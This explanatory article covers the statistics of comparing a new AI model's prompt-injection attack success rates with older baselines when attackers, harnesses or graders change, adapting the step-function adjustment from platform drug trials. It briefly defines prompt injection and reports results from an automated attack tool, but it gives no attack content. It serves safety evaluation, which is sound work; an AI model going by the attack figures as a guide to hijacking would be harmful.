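# Comparing a new AI model with old safety-test baselines when test conditions have drifted

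## Why an old baseline may not fit a new model

A safety evaluation usually compares a new AI model's score on a set of tests with an older model's score, called the baseline. The tests might be a few thousand attempts to trick the model into doing something harmful. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a score of 3% is good or bad. The comparison is fair only if both models took the same test, but AI safety tests rarely stay the same for long. Attackers learn, evaluators replace tasks that have become too easy, and engineers rewrite the software that runs the tests. Medical researchers face the same problem when new drugs join a trial halfway through. Their statisticians correct for it with a step-function adjustment, but that method relies on assumptions that can easily fail in AI tests.

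### Two scores, five weeks apart

On 24 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published results for its model Claude Opus 5. The *System Card* (2026) includes tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides an instruction in material the model will read while it works, such as an email it has to summarise. In the coding tests, Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and 0.56% of the attempts against Opus 5 succeeded.

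Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, reports that 56.87% of attempts to hijack the model succeeded in its main coding test, which again used 40 scenarios. This rate was about a hundred times the July figure because Gray Swan had since built a stronger Shade, with longer training and more varied attacks. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 against the stronger Shade, 90.93% of attempts succeeded, so Fable 5.1 did much better than Opus 5 under the same attack.

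The tested system changed along with the attacker. In September, Anthropic ran these tests for the first time with its blocking filters on, which hand some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 64% of Fable 5.1's requests in the main coding test went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. The 56.87% therefore reflects the whole system more than a single model. Anthropic also repeated the test with the older version of Shade, and Opus 5's result rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. The filters are the likely cause, since Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's requests in that test. Claude Sonnet 5, another older model, had no requests diverted, and its result barely changed, from 0.31% to 0.3%.

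In the browser tests the old score misleads in the opposite direction. Opus 5 scored 3.70% in July, on 129 simulated web environments. Fable 5.1 scored 2.64% in September, on 110. That looks like progress, until one sees that Opus 5 scored 2.09% on the September set. The difference between 2.64% and 2.09% is six successful attacks out of 1,100, far too few to rank the two models, but it gives no support to the idea that the new one is safer. (A careful statistician would not have been fooled by the July score either. The apparent gain is only about one and a half standard errors, even if one treats all the attempts as independent.)

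All this happened in under six weeks. Over a year, old and new results can stop being comparable at all. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers with ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against a model from November 2025 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Fable 5.1's figure for ten attempts is 0.7%, on a Gray Swan benchmark with attacks from 2026. Some of that fall is surely real, but nobody can work out how much from the two numbers.

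### The terms

Here, Fable 5.1 is the *new model*, first tested after the conditions changed. Opus 5 is the *reference model*, the older model that the evaluator compares it with. Sonnet 5 can serve as a *bridge model* because Anthropic tested it both before and after the change, and the difference between its two scores gives an estimate of the change's effect.

The *suite* is the set of test tasks. The *harness* is the software that runs the model on them. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) includes prompts, tools, memory and retries in the harness. The *grader* is the person or program that scores the output. A *period* is a stretch of time in which one can treat the attackers, suite, harness and grader as fixed, so July and September are two periods. *Drift* is the change in a model's score between periods caused by the test conditions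 rather than the model.

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful goals for which the grader judged that an attack succeeded. Anthropic calculates it over all attempts, as in the figures above, and also by scenario, where a scenario counts as a success if at least one of 200 attempts succeeds. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios in July and in all 40 with the stronger Shade.

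Changing the harness or the grader can change scores a lot. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, found that switching harnesses changed scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. When a second language model does the grading, the choice of that model can also affect scores. This is why OpenAI wants any controlled comparison to keep tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and to use either one harness for all systems or a standard set of harnesses that the evaluator picks beforehand.

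A *concurrent baseline* consists of the reference model's results from the period when the new model was tested, and a *non-concurrent baseline* consists of its results from an earlier period. Whether a baseline is concurrent therefore depends on the new model. Opus 5's July scores are non-concurrent for Fable 5.1, but they would be concurrent for a model first tested in July.

### The medical version of the problem

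The terms "concurrent" and "non-concurrent" come from platform trials. In an ordinary drug trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a treatment or to a control group, which gets a placebo or the standard care, and the trial ends when they have their answer. A platform trial continues as treatments join and leave, and all the treatments share one control group, so fewer patients have to be controls. When a drug joins in the second year, the trial already has a year's worth of control patients, and researchers may be tempted to count them.

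The objection to using earlier control patients is that they were not randomised between the control and the new drug, which had not yet joined the trial. Anything that changed in the meantime can be mistaken for an effect of the drug. *Developing generic templates to shape the future*, a paper on designing platform trials, lists changes in the patient population, the disease, the standard of care and the assessment of results. Lee and Wason (2020), in *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*, add that the staff get better at running the trial.

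| Platform trial | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Control group | Reference model |
| Treatment present before and after the newcomer joins | Bridge model |
| Treatment that joins later | New model |
| Earlier control patients | Non-concurrent baseline |
| Control patients recruited alongside the newcomer | Concurrent baseline |
| Change in patients, care or assessment | Change in attackers, suite, harness or grader |

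Drift in clinical trials can closely resemble drift in AI safety tests. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical liver disease trial in which doctors judge success from biopsies, and variation in how they judge is one source of drift. Safety tests have the same problem when graders vary in how they judge a model's answers. Evaluators have an advantage over doctors because they often know the exact day a new harness or suite came in, while a trial's periods begin and end when treatments join or leave, regardless of what is happening to the patients. Gradual changes, such as attackers improving a little every week, are harder to date.

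### False alarms and false reassurance

Scores vary even when nothing has changed, so an evaluator needs a rule for how large a difference must be to count. A *false positive*, or type 1 error, is a conclusion that the new model differs from the reference model when it does not. The *significance level* is the rate of false positives that the evaluator accepts in advance, often 5% in total, or 2.5% in each direction.

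Drug trial designers mostly worry about one error, a useless drug that looks effective, so Bofill Roig and colleagues run a one-sided test at 2.5%. Safety evaluators have to worry about errors in both directions. In a *false alarm*, the new model looks less safe than the reference model, which may delay a release or send engineers looking for a fault that does not exist. In a *false reassurance*, it looks safer, and people may then deploy it with fewer protections than it needs. The direction of the error depends on what changed. Stronger attackers cause a false alarm because the old baseline was measured against weaker ones, while an easier test suite causes a false reassurance. The coding comparison is worse than a plain false alarm because the two models do differ and the July score puts them in the wrong order.

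The significance level doesn't protect against drift in test conditions, because it accounts only for chance. Suppose two models are equally safe and attacks on them succeed 10% of the time. A new harness then raises the rate to 12% for any model. An evaluator who compares the new model's 12% with the reference model's old 10%, using 500 independent attempts for each, will raise a false alarm about 17% of the time instead of 2.5%. With 5,000 attempts each, the false alarm rate is about 89%. More data makes the problem worse because the test gets better at detecting a real difference that comes from the harness rather than the models.

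### Where models are unlike patients

An old baseline is a less severe problem for AI than for medicine because testers can often rerun an old model, as long as its developer still offers it, while medical researchers can't go back and treat last year's patients again. Anthropic got the September scores for Opus 5 by rerunning it.

Re-running the old model under the new conditions does not remove the problem. The old model may have changed since launch. OpenAI, in its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, warns that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ slightly from the figures at launch. The test may also be unfair to older models. Gray Swan trains the Shade attacker against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged on the latest ones. If the reference model is among those used to train Shade, a re-run will make the new model look better than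 it is. Similarly, Anthropic leaves some older models out of another benchmark because people had tailored attacks to them in Gray Swan's competitions.

The other difference is that every model can be tested on the same items. In the trials above, each patient gets one treatment, so the two groups contain different people, and some of the gap between them is due to chance in who ended up in which group. Two models can attempt the same 40 scenarios, and the evaluator can compare their scores on each one. Scenarios that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If scores across n items have variance σ² for both models, and the models' scores on the same item have correlation r, the variance of the average difference is 2σ²(1 − r)/n, compared with 2σ²/n for separate sets of items. A correlation of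 0.5 therefore halves the variance, as doubling the number of items would.

Pairing does not correct for drift in the attacker or the harness, and across periods it works only for items that stayed in the suite. Also, 200 attempts at one scenario provide less information than 200 patients in a medical study, because the attempts all test the same scenario. Formulas from medicine that assume independent patients will make an evaluation look more precise than it is.

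### Three ways to use the old results

An evaluator with old results for the reference model can pool them with any new results without correction, adjust them for drift using a bridge model, or ignore them and use only results from the new model's own period. Anthropic's figures are complete enough to try all three on Opus 5. The adjusted row below uses the crudest version of the adjustment, which adds the change in Sonnet 5's score to the July score. The full step-function adjustment is a regression that also gives some weight to the September results.

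| Baseline for Opus 5 | Coding, stronger Shade | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| July score alone | 0.56% | 3.70% |
| July and September pooled | 45.7% | 2.96% |
| July score, adjusted with Sonnet 5 | 19.72% | 3.05% |
| September score alone | 90.93% | 2.09% |
| *Fable 5.1, for comparison* | *56.87%* | *2.64%* |

In the coding column, only the September score puts the models in the right order. Pooling halves the error but still produces a false alarm. The adjustment does worse than pooling because it assumes that the change of conditions moved Opus 5 as far as Sonnet 5, when Sonnet 5 rose by about 19 points and Opus 5 by about 90. In the browser column, the adjustment at least moves the baseline in the right direction, by about two fifths of the distance. This is a real case, but a switch to a far stronger attacker is about as severe a change as one could pick, and one bridge model is weak evidence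 for any conclusion.

Medical statisticians also disagree about whether to use earlier controls. According to Lee and Wason, most researchers want only concurrent controls for a newly added treatment, while others accept earlier ones after a correction for trends. Lee and Wason themselves would exclude earlier controls wherever strict control of false positives matters, and otherwise see some benefit in including them if the trend is small enough. Bofill Roig and colleagues favor adjustment more, especially in small trials, where the gain in precision can outweigh some bias. They accept pooling without adjustment only where the environment is stable and outcomes show no trend, for instance in a short trial with an objective outcome and long-established care. Few tests with a live attacker meet these conditions.

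The September row would leave little to argue about, but it is sometimes expensive or unavailable. Anthropic could make 8,000 automated attempts on Opus 5, but an evaluator who pays human experts to attack a model may be able to afford only a few dozen attempts on the reference model, which makes the old results attractive again. If the developer has withdrawn the reference model, there is no September row, and the correction for drift depends entirely on the bridge.

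## How the step-function adjustment works

The step-function adjustment uses a regression to estimate the drift and correct the reference model's old score. If the evaluator also has some new results for the reference model, the regression determines how much weight to give the corrected score.

### The regression

A regression is an equation that predicts an average result from known facts about each run, in this case which model ran and in which period. Lee and Wason studied this one for measurements on a continuous scale, and Bofill Roig and colleagues extended it to outcomes that are either a success or a failure. With one reference model, one bridge model and one new model, the equation is:

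g(E(Y)) = η₀ + θ₁·B + θ₂·N + ν·P

Y is the result of a single run, and E(Y) is its expected value, which is the success rate when each run either succeeds or fails. B is 1 for runs of the bridge model, N is 1 for runs of the new model, and P is 1 for runs in period 2; each is 0 otherwise. All three are 0 for the reference model in period 1, so η₀ is its level under the old conditions. θ₁ is the gap between the bridge model and the reference model. θ₂ is the gap between the new model and the reference model, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

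The remaining term, ν, is the drift, a single step up or down when the conditions change. The equation uses the same ν for every model and adds it to the other terms. This assumes that drift is equal across models and additive.

The link function g sets the scale on which ν is added. For scores, g is the identity, which leaves the average unchanged, so ν is measured in points. For successes and failures, g is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. Adding ν on this scale multiplies every model's odds by the same factor. It also keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, whereas adding 20 percentage points directly to a success rate of 85% would give an impossible 105%.

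### Combining old and new results

To judge the new model, the evaluator needs the reference model's average under period-2 conditions. Write y for an average and n for a number of runs, each with two digits. The first digit is the model (0 for reference, 1 for bridge, 2 for new) and the second is the period. If g is the identity and single runs have variance σ², there are two independent ways to estimate the baseline:

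- New runs of the reference model give y₀₂, with variance σ²/n₀₂.
- Its old runs, corrected for drift, give y₀₁ + (y₁₂ − y₁₁), with variance σ²(1/n₀₁ + 1/n₁₁ + 1/n₁₂).

Under equal drift both have the same expected value, so any weighted average of them is unbiased. The most precise one weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, and this is what fitting the regression by least squares produces:

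baseline = (1 − ϱ)·y₀₂ + ϱ·[y₀₁ + (y₁₂ − y₁₁)]

ϱ = (1/n₀₂) / (1/n₀₁ + 1/n₀₂ + 1/n₁₁ + 1/n₁₂)

The estimate of θ₂ is y₂₂ minus this baseline. The borrowing weight ϱ depends only on the numbers of runs, not on their results. The baseline's variance is (1 − ϱ)σ²/n₀₂, so borrowing cuts the variance by a proportion ϱ.

The new model's results don't affect the baseline, because the new model has only one average and its own coefficient, θ₂, which takes whatever value fits that average. The four averages from the older models then determine the other three coefficients, and the extra average makes borrowing possible. Without a bridge model there is no extra average, so the reference model's two averages fix η₀ and ν exactly, and its old results don't affect the comparison. Lee and Wason also simulated this version, and it had the lowest power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of all the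 methods they tried.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator makes 500 independent attack attempts on each model in each period, and the attack success rates are as follows.

| Model | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 50% |
| Bridge | 20% | 30% |
| New | not tested | 50% |

The new model is exactly as safe as the reference model, but pooling all the reference model's results gives a baseline of 45%, which makes the new model look 5 points worse. If these are the true rates, about 45% of tests at the usual 5% significance level would show the new model to be less safe.

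The adjustment adds the bridge model's 10-point rise to the old 40%, which gives 50%. The reference model's new runs also give 50%, so the baseline is 50% whatever ϱ is, and the false alarm disappears. In practice, the two estimates may not match exactly. If the new runs had given 52% by chance, ϱ would affect the baseline. With equal numbers of runs, ϱ is 0.25, so the baseline would be 0.75 × 52 + 0.25 × 50 = 51.5%.

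A logistic regression, which works in log-odds, gives a slightly different answer. The reference model's odds went from 2:3 to 1:1, a factor of 1.5, while the bridge model's went from 1:4 to 3:7, a factor of about 1.7, so drift that is equal in percentage points is unequal in log-odds. Applying the bridge model's factor corrects the old score to 53.3%, while the full regression puts the baseline at about 50.7%. The error is small here, but choosing the wrong scale can raise the false-positive rate.

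The regression also improves on the crude correction that put Claude Opus 5's coding baseline at 19.72%. If each model had the same number of attempts in both periods, the regression gives three quarters of the weight to the September score of 90.93%, and the baseline is 73.1%. Fable 5.1, at 56.87%, then correctly looks safer than Opus 5. The baseline is still almost 18 points too low because Sonnet 5 drifted much less than Opus 5.

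### What the old results are worth

ϱ can also be read in terms of sample size. Without any borrowing, an equally precise baseline would require n₀₂ + 1/(1/n₀₁ + 1/n₁₁ + 1/n₁₂) new runs of the reference model.

| Reference, old runs | Bridge, old runs | Bridge, new runs | Reference, new runs | ϱ | Equivalent new runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0.25 | 667 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 0.77 | 217 |
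| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.97 | 1,717 |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 500 | 0.08 | 542 |
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 1 | 167 |

Borrowing helps most when new runs of the reference model are scarce. If the model is no longer available, ϱ is 1 and the corrected old score is the whole baseline. In that case, 500 old runs are only as informative as 167 new ones, and ϱ can't be a reduction in variance because there is no new baseline to improve on.

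The borrowed part is always worth fewer runs than the n₁₂ new runs of the bridge model. So if both models cost the same to run, an evaluator gets more precision from re-running the reference model than from re-running the bridge. This hardly matters in a drug trial, because the researchers are testing the bridge treatment anyway. In AI testing, the adjustment makes sense mainly when the bridge model's new results already exist, or when the reference model has become expensive or unavailable. Extra bridge models help, with diminishing returns. With equal numbers of runs everywhere, using three bridges instead of one raises ϱ from 0.25 to 0.375, and ϱ can't exceed 0.5 however many are added.

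A 25% cut in the baseline's variance reduces the variance of the comparison by a smaller percentage, because the new model's score has its own sampling error. If the new model has as many runs as the others, the variance of the difference between its score and the baseline falls by 12.5%. That would raise a test's power from 80% to about 85%.

Lee and Wason's simulations support borrowing from old controls more than their summary suggests, at least where concurrent controls are few and drift is equal. They describe the period-adjusted regression as equivalent to using concurrent controls only, but the method they compared it with estimates all the treatment effects jointly. The algebra shows that this joint method already borrows from old controls through the bridge treatment. When 80% of the controls had joined before the new treatment, it had up to 15 percentage points more power than a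 plain comparison with concurrent controls. The formula gives ϱ = 0.4 for that case.

Adjusting for a good predictor of the outcome is often an easier way to gain precision than using old controls. *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends* (Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues, 2026) simulated trials with three periods of 100 patients each. Using old controls lowered the variance of the estimated effect from 0.024 to 0.022. In trials where one patient characteristic strongly predicted the outcome, adjusting for it lowered the variance from at least 0.10 to less than 0.03. *Identification and estimation of causal effects using non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (Santacatterina, Macchiavelli Girón and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that measuring good predictors of the outcome matters more than using old controls. In safety testing, the obvious predictor is the difficulty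 of each scenario, which a paired comparison on the same scenarios already takes into account.

### Drift that is not a step

Attackers usually improve gradually rather than in a single step, but the adjustment still works because the formula uses only the averages for each period. Let f(t) be the drift at time t, and let m₁ and m₂ be its averages over periods 1 and 2. If every model's runs are spread over a period in the same way, drift adds the same amount to each model's average for that period, m₁ in period 1 and m₂ in period 2. The regression then estimates ν as m₂ − m₁, regardless of the path f(t) took.

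Lee and Wason tested the step-function adjustment in simulations. When the true drift was a step of 0.08 standard deviations, pooling biased the estimated effect by up to 0.060, and a regression with a straight-line trend biased it by up to 0.031. The step-function regression had no measurable bias, whether the true drift was a step or a straight line. This is a good reason to prefer it even when no one thinks the drift was actually a step.

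The condition about how runs are spread is easy to break. Suppose attackers gain one point a week during period 1, which lasts ten weeks, and the evaluator tests the bridge model in weeks 1 to 5 and the reference model in weeks 6 to 10. The reference model then faces attackers who are 5 points better on average. If the evaluator spreads the runs evenly in period 2, the corrected old score is 5 points too high. The final baseline is 1.25 points too high if ϱ is 0.25, and 5 points too high if the reference model is no longer available.

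Random assignment prevents this on average, and block randomisation prevents it almost completely. In block randomisation, researchers give each treatment a fixed number of places in each small block of patients and shuffle the order within the block. In period 1, Bofill Roig and colleagues used blocks of four patients, with two on the control and two on the first treatment. In period 2, they used blocks of twelve. An evaluator can do the same by shuffling the models within small batches of attack sessions. This matters most for human attackers who learn over weeks. With a fixed automated attacker, the evaluator can test all the models on the same day.

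If the evaluator doesn't know when the conditions changed, they can divide the calendar into equal intervals and give each its own shift. Bofill Roig, König and colleagues (2022), in *Two approaches to analyze platform trials incorporating non-concurrent controls*, note that very short intervals remove the bias under equal drift but make the estimate noisier. They also point out that a Bayesian method that smooths the drift over time and a network meta-analysis use the same principle as the regression. Both estimate the drift from all the treatments and use it to correct the old controls, so both also need equal drift.

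### When one period is noisier

To have the right false-positive rate, the test needs a correct standard error as well as an unbiased baseline. Ordinary linear regression estimates a single error variance for both periods, which is wrong for each period if their true variances differ.

Bofill Roig and colleagues show this with an extreme case that has no drift in period 1, then a steady climb to five standard deviations by the end of the trial. The false-positive rate, which should have been 2.5%, was 3.3% with simple randomisation and 0.7% with block randomisation. The comparison depends mostly on period 2, where the climb spreads out the results, so a variance averaged over both periods is too small. With block randomisation, the climb largely cancels out of the comparison but still inflates the measured spread, which makes the test too conservative. With a moderate drift of 0.15 standard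 deviations, the rate was 2.5% with both methods.

A change of grader could distort the results more than this. Suppose individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points under the old grader and 20 under a less consistent new one, with equal numbers of runs for each model in each period. A two-sided test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would then have an actual rate of about 9%. If the old grader were the noisier one, the rate would be below 1%, and the test would miss real differences. Letting the regression estimate a separate variance for each period corrects this.

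Logistic regression avoids the problem because the success rate determines the variance of a success-or-failure outcome. In the same extreme simulation with outcomes of this kind, the false-positive rate stayed at 2.5% under both kinds of randomisation. Logistic regression still assumes that runs are independent, and repeated attempts at the same scenario are not.

### Choosing the bridge after seeing its score

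Evaluators often choose which old models to re-run, and that choice can bias the baseline even without drift. Krotka, Posch and Bofill Roig (2025), in *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, studied trials that drop the first treatment if its early results are poor. If the treatment is dropped, n₁₂ and ϱ are zero and the old controls are not used. If it stays, this may be partly because the control group did unusually badly in period 1 by chance, and the regression then borrows from those results.

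Suppose a lab re-runs an old model only if it looked safer than the reference model in period 1. The two are equally safe, with attack success rates near 50%, and each has 150 attempts per period. When the old model qualifies as a bridge, it was probably a bit lucky and the reference model a bit unlucky. The formula of Krotka and colleagues then puts the baseline 1.2 points too high on average, which makes the new model look safer than it is. This bias is small next to the standard error of about 5 points, but if the reference model can't be re-run, ϱ is 1 and the bias grows to 4.6 points. Krotka and colleagues propose subtracting an estimate of the bias, but an evaluator can avoid it by choosing the bridge models before seeing their scores.

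### The new model's own drift

Rearranging the formula for θ₂ shows which models have to drift alike:

θ₂ = (y₂₂ − y₀₂) + ϱ·[(y₁₁ − y₀₁) − (y₁₂ − y₀₂)]

The first bracket is the plain comparison in period 2. The square bracket is the change in the gap between the bridge and reference models from one period to the next, and its expected value is zero if they drift alike. The new model appears only once, as y₂₂, under the new conditions. A new harness may suit it far better than it suits the older models, but this causes no bias because the test measures how the new model compares with the reference model under period-2 conditions, including the effect of the harness.

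How the new model would have done in period 1 is a separate question. Santacatterina and colleagues warn against averaging a treatment's effect over the whole trial, because that requires a guess about periods before the treatment joined, which the trial's data can't test. They recommend estimating the effect only for the time when the treatment was available. Bofill Roig and colleagues (2026) take the same view and use old controls only to make that estimate more precise. AI evaluators are better placed if they have kept the old attackers, because they can run the new model against them.

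If the new model stays in testing through several periods and its lead changes, the regression returns an average lead, because it has only one θ₂. In one of the 2026 simulations, a treatment's effect was 1 in one period and 4 in the next, and the regression gave about 2.2. The latest period is probably the one that matters for a decision about deploying a model now. A gap that is constant in log-odds can also change in percentage points. In another example from the same paper, a treatment's advantage stayed at 1.2 in log-odds, but it averaged 12.5 percentage points over the periods when the treatment was available and was 8.0 points in the last of them.

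So only the reference and bridge models have to drift by the same amount. If they don't, the baseline is off by ϱ times the difference between their drifts. An evaluator who has re-run the reference model can compare its change, y₀₂ − y₀₁, with the bridge model's, y₁₂ − y₁₁, although with few runs only a large difference will be detectable. If the reference model is no longer available, there is no y₀₂, and the evaluator has to assume equal drift. ϱ is 1 in this case, so if the assumption is wrong, the baseline is off by the full difference.

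## The 2022 simulation study: when false positives rise

An evaluator can rarely be sure that the reference and bridge models drifted by the same amount. Bofill Roig and colleagues tested what happens when drift differs between groups by simulating trials in which they chose each group's drift. They could also make the new treatment exactly as good as the control, so that every simulated trial that declared it better was a false positive.

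### The simulated trials

Each trial had two periods. In period 1, 125 patients received the control and 125 received the first treatment, which acts as the bridge. In period 2, another 125 patients joined each of these groups, and 250 received the new treatment. The researchers used a one-sided test at the 2.5% level to check whether the new treatment was better than the control. They simulated 100,000 trials for each scenario, enough to measure a rate of 2.5% to within about 0.1 percentage points.

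Some scenarios had continuous outcomes. Individual patients' outcomes had a standard deviation of 1, and in period 1 the control group averaged 0 and the bridge group averaged 0.25. In other scenarios, patients either responded to treatment or did not. The control group's response rate in period 1 was 70%, and the bridge group's was 81% when the bridge treatment was helpful and 48% when it was harmful.

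The drift either jumped when the new treatment joined, rose in a straight line from the first patient to the last, or rose at first and later fell (an inverted U). In some scenarios all the groups drifted equally, and in others the control and the new treatment drifted equally but the bridge drifted by a different amount.

### What the simulations found

Under equal drift, the step-function adjustment kept the false-positive rate at 2.5% for all three shapes and had more power than a comparison with concurrent controls only. The formulas for the baseline's variance give the adjustment about a 71% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.25 standard deviations, compared with 63% for concurrent controls only. Pooling all the controls would raise this to 80%, but only if there were no drift.

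The results changed when the bridge drifted by a different amount from the control. In one set of scenarios, the control's average rose by 0.1 between the periods. When the bridge rose by less than that, the false-positive rate went up, passing 5% in the worst cases. (The published text has "0.05%", but this must be a misprint for 0.05, since 0.05% would be far below the intended rate.) When the bridge rose by more, the rate could fall below 1%, and the test lost power.

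Response rates followed the same pattern, but the error was larger when the bridge treatment was harmful, and the false-positive rate then went above 10%. Part of the reason is probably that log-odds are easier to estimate near 50% than near 80%, so the regression gives more weight to the harmful bridge. With these sample sizes and response rates, the borrowing weight ϱ is about 0.29 for the harmful bridge and 0.22 for the helpful one.

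Gradual drift increased false positives less than a sudden jump of the same final size. A linear rise to 0.1 raises the period 2 average by only 0.05 more than the period 1 average, so any mismatch between the groups is half as large. False positives also increased less in trials with a third period, where the bridge treatment left before the end and so overlapped less with the new treatment. The shorter overlap reduced both the weight on old controls and the gain in power.

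Bofill Roig and colleagues also tested the regression with a straight-line trend. This version had more power when the drift was a straight line, but under unequal drift it did even worse than the step function.

### The size of the bias

A short calculation explains these results. The adjustment adds the bridge's drift to the old score instead of the reference model's own, and the corrected score has weight ϱ in the baseline. The new model's score relative to the baseline is therefore too high by:

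bias = ϱ × (reference drift − bridge drift)

How much this matters depends on the standard error (SE) of the comparison, which measures how much the estimated difference varies by chance. A one-sided test at 2.5% declares a difference when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. A positive bias gives every estimate a head start, so the false-positive rate becomes:

false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(1.96 − bias/SE)

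Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With no bias, the formula gives 2.5%.

In the simulated trials, ϱ is 0.25. The variance of the comparison is 1/250 for the new treatment plus 0.75/125 for the baseline, or 0.01 in total, so the standard error is 0.1. If the control drifts by 0.1 and the bridge doesn't drift, the bias is 0.025, a quarter of a standard error, and the false-positive rate is about 4.4%. The table keeps the control's drift at 0.1 and varies the bridge's.

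| Bridge drift | Bias | New treatment wrongly declared better | New treatment wrongly declared worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | +0.050 | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| 0 | +0.025 | 4.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | −0.025 | 1.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.3 | −0.050 | 0.7% | 7.2% |

According to the formula, the false-positive rate passes 5% only if the bridge falls by about 0.03 while the control rises by 0.1. The rate drops below 1% only if the bridge rises by about 0.25. At this sample size, only a fairly large mismatch does serious harm.

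Pooling would do worse in most of these cases. With equal numbers of old and new controls, a drift of 0.1 gives the pooled baseline a bias of 0.05 and a false-positive rate of about 8%, however much the bridge drifts. The adjustment produces more false positives than pooling only if the bridge falls by more than about 0.12 while the control rises by 0.1, so adjusting is still better than no correction when the bridge drifts in the right direction but not far enough.

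The last column of the table matters more for AI than for medicine. A drug trial with a bridge that drifts too much is unlikely to lead to approval of a useless drug, so statisticians call the test conservative. But the test also loses power. With a bridge drift of 0.25, the chance of detecting a real benefit of 0.25 falls to about 57%, which is lower than with no old controls. For a safety evaluator, unequal drift in either direction makes one of the two serious errors more likely.

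When the score is an attack success rate, a higher score means a less safe model. A bridge that drifts up too little therefore makes the baseline too low and causes false alarms, while one that drifts up too much makes it too high and causes false reassurance.

### Why more data makes it worse

As with an uncorrected baseline, more runs shrink the standard error but not the bias. If the control drifts by 0.1 and the bridge doesn't drift, making every group ten times as large would cut the standard error from 0.1 to about 0.032 and raise the false-positive rate from 4.4% to about 12%.

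The next table continues this calculation and adds the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that combines bias and chance variation. In each row, the new model has twice as many runs as the number in the first column.

| Runs per older model in each period | False-positive rate with old results | Typical error with old results | Typical error without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 4.4% | 0.103 | 0.110 |
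| 1,250 | 12% | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| 12,500 | 71% | 0.027 | 0.011 |

With 125 runs, the old results make the estimate slightly more accurate despite the bias. With 1,250 runs, they make it less accurate, and with 12,500, the typical error is about two and a half times as large as it would be without them. Old results therefore do the most harm in large automated evaluations. The new baseline there is already precise, so the old results add bias while removing little chance variation.

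There is a simple rule for when borrowing pays. Call the difference between the reference model's drift and the bridge's drift the drift gap. If single runs have standard deviation σ, borrowing reduces the mean squared error only when the drift gap, ignoring its sign, is smaller than:

σ × √(1/n₀₁ + 1/n₀₂ + 1/n₁₁ + 1/n₁₂)

As before, the n's are the numbers of runs of the reference model (0) and the bridge model (1) in each period. Setting the squared bias equal to the variance that borrowing removes gives the limit, which is about 0.18 standard deviations in the simulated trials.

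For attack success rates near 50%, σ is about 50 percentage points. Borrowing then helps only if the drift gap is under about 4.5 points with 500 independent attempts on each older model in each period, or under 1.4 points with 5,000. If the evaluator can run only 50 new attempts on the reference model but has 5,000 in each of the other three groups, the limit is about 7 points.

The same expression also gives the standard error of an evaluator's estimate of the drift gap. In a trial the size of the simulated one, a test for unequal drift at the 5% level would detect a gap of 0.1 only about 9% of the time. With ten times as many patients, it would detect the gap about 42% of the time, but at that size borrowing would already do more harm than good. Failing to detect a difference in drift is therefore weak evidence that the drift was equal.

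### A bridge that barely moves

In the earlier worked example, the reference model's attack success rate rose from 40% to 50% and the bridge model's from 20% to 30%. Suppose instead that the bridge model's rate rises only from 20% to 22%, perhaps because the attackers' new methods rely on a weakness it mostly lacks. The new model is still exactly as safe as the reference model, with a rate of 50%.

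The corrected old score is now 40 + 2 = 42%, which is 8 points too low. With equal numbers of runs, ϱ is 0.25. The baseline is then 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 42 = 48%, so the new model looks 2 points less safe than the reference model. If the developer has withdrawn the reference model, ϱ is 1, the baseline is 42%, and the new model looks 8 points less safe.

With 500 independent attempts on each model in each period, a spurious difference of 2 points raises the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to about 10%. With 5,000 attempts, the rate is about 58%. If the reference model is no longer available, the rate is about 50% even with 500 attempts.

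Switching to log-odds barely helps. The bridge model's odds rose by a factor of about 1.13, while the reference model's rose by a factor of 1.5. Applying the bridge model's factor to the old score gives 42.9% instead of 42%, which is still about 7 points too low.

The error can also make the new model look safer than it is. If the bridge model had risen from 20% to 38%, the corrected old score would be 58%, and the baseline would be 52% with ϱ at 0.25. The error would then be 2 points, or 8 points if the reference model were unavailable.

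### Equal in points, unequal in log-odds

The original version of that example also showed that drift can be equal in points but unequal in log-odds. With the simulated response rates, the error can go in either direction. The control's rate rose 5 points, from 70% to 75%. This multiplied the rate by about 1.07 and the odds by about 1.29, which adds 0.25 to the log-odds.

If a bridge treatment drifted by the same amount, its final value would depend on how "the same amount" is defined. The brackets show the change in log-odds, which must be 0.25 for a logistic regression to be unbiased.

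| Bridge in period 1 | Same change in points | Same ratio of rates | Same change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 86.0% (+0.37) | 86.8% (+0.43) | 84.6% (+0.25) |
| 48% | 53.0% (+0.20) | 51.4% (+0.14) | 54.3% (+0.25) |

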